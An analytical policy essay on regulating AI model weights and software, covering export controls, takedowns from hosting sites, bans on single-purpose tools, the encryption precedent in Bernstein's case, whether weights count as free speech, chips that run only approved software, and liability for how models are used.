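The six-month test was strict. For weights of 1.4 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3 in compressed form, it works out at 89 kilobytes, or roughly 15,000 words of text, per second. A popular chatbot sends out more than that, so its developer would have needed the narrow interface. Customers could still use models over the internet without a licence.

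Nobody learned how well this would have worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the parts that the administration formally removed in November 2026. Leading developers already had commercial reasons to guard their weights, so the main gain would probably have been a common security standard that officials could inspect.

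### Why publication is exempt

BIS limited the control on weights to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", so developers could still publish their weights. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights, since keeping those secret would achieve little.

US export rules mostly stop applying to software once it is published, which means the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. An American can therefore put a new version of PyTorch online without asking which countries its users live in.

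Under 4E091, a company would have needed a licence to send its model's weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them publicly. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this to trying to "restrict access to the factory while the blueprints are posted online", and finds no clearly workable solution.

The exemption makes more sense if it reflects what officials can realistically enforce. Licensing can stop a company from quietly passing a secret model to a foreign army, but it can't retrieve a file that strangers have already copied. Unlike a private transfer, open publication also lets researchers everywhere examine the model.

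Congress or the Commerce Department could still narrow the exemption. Since 2020 the export rules have covered computer files that a 3D printer or automated machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even if somebody posts them online. Some encryption software also remains under special rules. A similar exception could require a company to get a licence before publishing the weights of a model that officials consider dangerous. The licence requirement would have to apply before the first upload, and it would not restrict Chinese developers.

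### Taking models off hosting sites

Most people get open models from Hugging Face and open code from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. These sites are an obvious control point because either can remove a file within minutes. Several past removals and blocks show the effects of restricting access.

In June 2022 the AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. Hugging Face disabled downloads within days. By then people had already downloaded copies, and one remained available from the Internet Archive.

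Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Users moved many of them to Hugging Face, where the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 in July. The same month, Civitai blocked visitors from Britain because it thought the country's online safety law would be too expensive to follow. British users could get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides a visitor's location.

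Country-wide blocks have also had mixed results. In 2019 GitHub limited the accounts of users in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions, but they could still access public code. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Chinese developers use mirror sites and ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting service, and have still become the leading publishers of open-weight models.

Removing a model from a site is much more effective before many people have downloaded it. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 0.1% chance of posting it somewhere else. By the same formula that gives an inspector's chance of finding a missing chip, the model has about a 10% chance of reappearing after 100 downloads and is almost certain to reappear after 10,000. The formula is a simplification, because real downloaders aren't independent or equally determined, and news of a removal may encourage them to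 repost. Still, it shows why a site can make an obscure model disappear but is unlikely to succeed with a popular one. File size is a modest obstacle. At a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one person would need about 52 hours to share 1.4 terabytes, and file-sharing networks split the work among many people.

Hosting sites would be more useful to regulators before a model is published than after. A law could require them to hold back a very large new model until its developer shows that it has registered or completed certain tests. A developer could post the files on its own website instead, but it would then be easy to identify. An anonymous group using a file-sharing network would be much harder to stop.

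### Banning tools with one purpose

Lawmakers can also make it a crime to possess a particular tool, so that the ban applies to every copy wherever it came from. The British government took this approach to AI tools for making images of child sexual abuse in its Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed for this purpose, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

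This offence is one of the few restrictions on software that could affect a small group fine-tuning a downloaded model, and it applies however much compute the group used. Someone who adapts an ordinary image model to produce abuse images commits a crime by making the adapted version, and again by sharing it. Police still have to find the person, but they don't have to catch them producing an image first.

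The law can be strict because the tool has no legitimate users, but it still needs exceptions. Developers want to check that their own models can't produce such images, and doing so could break the law. In November 2025 the British government therefore proposed letting authorised organisations carry out these tests.

The same approach works badly for tools with both good and bad uses. Britain has had an offence for hacking tools since 2008, but security staff use many of the same programs as criminals, so prosecutors have to show what the supplier intended or believed. A general-purpose model that finds software flaws would raise this problem on a much larger scale. A ban on narrow tools can deal with a model adapted for one crime, but not with a general model that can also help commit it.

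### What happened with encryption

The US government has tried before to stop people from spreading software. Until the 1990s, its export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon, because foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their messages.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in two short programs, and later wrote instructions in plain English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, it said he needed an export licence for all three. He sued in 1995.

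By the time the case reached an appeals court, the Commerce Department had taken over the export rules, under which posting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it. Printed code was exempt, but the same code on a floppy disk needed a licence. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused could not challenge the decision in court.

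In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers write source code partly for each other to read, much as mathematicians write equations. The government argued that code is different because it can operate a machine, but the majority replied that having a useful function doesn't remove the protection for expression. They held that the licensing rules were an unlawful *prior restraint*, a restriction on speech before publication, because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, with no firm deadline and no court review.

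The third judge thought this misunderstood what the software was for. Most people who download an encryption program want to hide their messages and have no interest in reading the code. Exporting it was therefore closer to supplying a tool than to making a speech.

This case has limited legal force, though people often cite it as proof that "code is speech". The judges wrote that they were not calling all software expressive. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein lost a revised claim in 2003 because he no longer had the right to sue. A different appeals court held in 2000 that the US constitution protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does.

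Ostrowski concludes that the encryption controls failed because the information was already circulating and foreigners could develop their own encryption. Much evidence supports this. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and volunteers later exported a new version legally by printing its source code in books and scanning them in Europe.

The controls did affect large companies. American firms sold foreign customers web browsers with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. A French researcher found one in about eight days in 1995. The weak keys made ordinary people less secure without doing much to stop a determined criminal. As late as 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption, because servers still supported it. A control on AI software might have similar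 effects, with companies obeying it in their products and volunteers ignoring it.

### Are weights speech?

The reasoning in Bernstein's case fits PyTorch quite well, because people write training programs in readable languages, discuss them and teach them at universities. Mark and Scher think the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers this code, although a company's private code might get less protection than a student's.

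Mark and Scher think First Amendment protection for code probably doesn't cover weights, because people don't choose individual parameters to express ideas and can't read a parameter to find out what it means. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) similarly describes weights as mainly instructions for a machine. This makes them more like *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. Mark and Scher read the Bernstein opinion as refusing to protect object code, but the court's holding was only about source code.

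Others object on First Amendment grounds. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models. Other arguments concern what the models produce. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's limits. Paradis's *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) argues that laws aimed at language models should face the toughest legal test.

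The argument from outputs is strongest against a law that controls what a model can say about politics. It gives less support to publishing the weights of a model that can write working cyberattacks, because a right to read a book doesn't imply a right to own the machine that printed it. The right to the output and the right to the machine are harder to separate for a language model, however, since often the only way to make the model safer is to change what it writes.

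Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate them. Mark and Scher distinguish between banning publication and requiring a licence. To classify AI research as secret and ban its publication, officials would have to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, which is hard to do for a future risk. Requiring a licence to release a model would face an easier test, provided that the law had clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and that the government had to justify each refusal. Courts have upheld several software restrictions since Bernstein's case, including ones on nuclear simulation software and on files for making guns.

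The June 2026 letter to Anthropic met few of these conditions, since it came with no published standard. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, said AI's most important legal questions that summer came from the First Amendment. But he also said, in remarks quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, that he wanted people to get beyond the slogan that code is speech.

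If Mark and Scher are right, the law protects frameworks most and leaves the government freer to restrict the release of weights. Frameworks were a poor target for regulation anyway, and a rule on weights could achieve more. But no court has settled how far the law protects the release of weights, and Trevino and Nikolich were still examining the question in *Securing the Weights* (April 2026).

### Chips that run only approved software

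Because software is easy to copy, some people propose having the hardware check it. Computers now run any program that nobody has blocked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has suggested that chips instead run only programs shown to be safe.

One method is *proof-carrying code*. The developer attaches a mathematical proof that the program obeys certain rules, and the chip checks the proof before it runs the program. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, so the chip could do this without relying on the developer's honesty or contacting an office for approval.

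A simpler method is to accept only programs with an approved digital signature. Bernabei and colleagues point out that Apple already uses its chips to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones. So the basic idea works, at least for a company that designs both the chip and the phone.

Limiting chips to approved software is much harder for AI, because a chip treats a model's weights as data. An approved copy of PyTorch uses the same multiplications to run a harmless model and a dangerous one, so the check would have to cover the weights as well as the program. Training would be harder still to check, since the weights change at every step and the finished model doesn't exist when the check has to be made. A researcher who runs hundreds of small experiments a week could hardly wait for approval of each.

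Nobody knows how to write the proof either. Engineers can prove that a small program never reads another program's memory, but they have no mathematical definition of "will not help anyone build a biological weapon" to check against billions of weights.

In 2021 Nvidia tried a modest version of a chip that blocks certain work. To keep gaming cards from going to cryptocurrency miners, it made its new RTX 3060 detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 outside programmers had found a way around it on most of the affected cards. The limit only had to detect one well-known calculation, while an AI chip would have to assess any model that anyone might write.

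The proposal would also need all major chip designers, including Huawei, to take part, or developers would buy unrestricted chips. Existing hardware would continue to run any software for years.

If chips accepted only signed software, whoever held the signing key would have the power to decide which companies and researchers could use a computer for AI. Apple has faced political pressure over its similar control of iPhone apps. In 2019, after criticism from Chinese state media, it removed an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. Proof-carrying code would leave less to an official's discretion, but someone would still have to define what counts as safe.

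A limited version is easier to defend. A government could require approval only for jobs that use thousands of data-centre chips at once, and exempt laptops and small clusters. This would be close to a licence for large training runs, enforced by the hardware. It would not stop someone from running a downloaded model on a gaming card.

### Regulating use instead

Ostrowski would regulate how people use software rather than the software itself. He gives the example of a non-profit that publishes a free program for recognising moving objects. If a car company puts the program in a self-driving car and the car hits someone, the company should pay, because it chose to use the program where a mistake could kill people.

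Like Howard, he expects rules on development to crush open-source projects and favour large companies. Large companies can pay for audits and cover their customers' legal costs, but volunteer projects can't. Volunteer projects also don't know who their users are, so they couldn't meet a duty to check them. Rules on use can also rely on existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews medical devices that use machine learning, and New York has made it illegal to spread fake pornography of real people without their consent.

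The main reply comes from a principle of accident law that Ostrowski himself discusses. The duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. A developer often knows the most about its model and can fix a fault once for all users. But who can prevent harm most cheaply depends on the case. If a criminal uses a fake voice to trick a family into sending money, the company that runs the voice service is better placed to stop it than the family is. If the criminal tricks a bank, the bank may be better placed than the voice company, since it already checks its customers' identities and deals with fraud every day.

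This supports Ostrowski's position on ordinary harms and on frameworks. PyTorch's maintainers can't tell which users will train a dangerous model and can't stop those who do, so making the maintainers liable would discourage useful work and prevent almost no harm.

It supports him much less for the most capable models. A court can make a car company pay for an accident, but no user of a model could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Also, only the developer can act before the weights are public.
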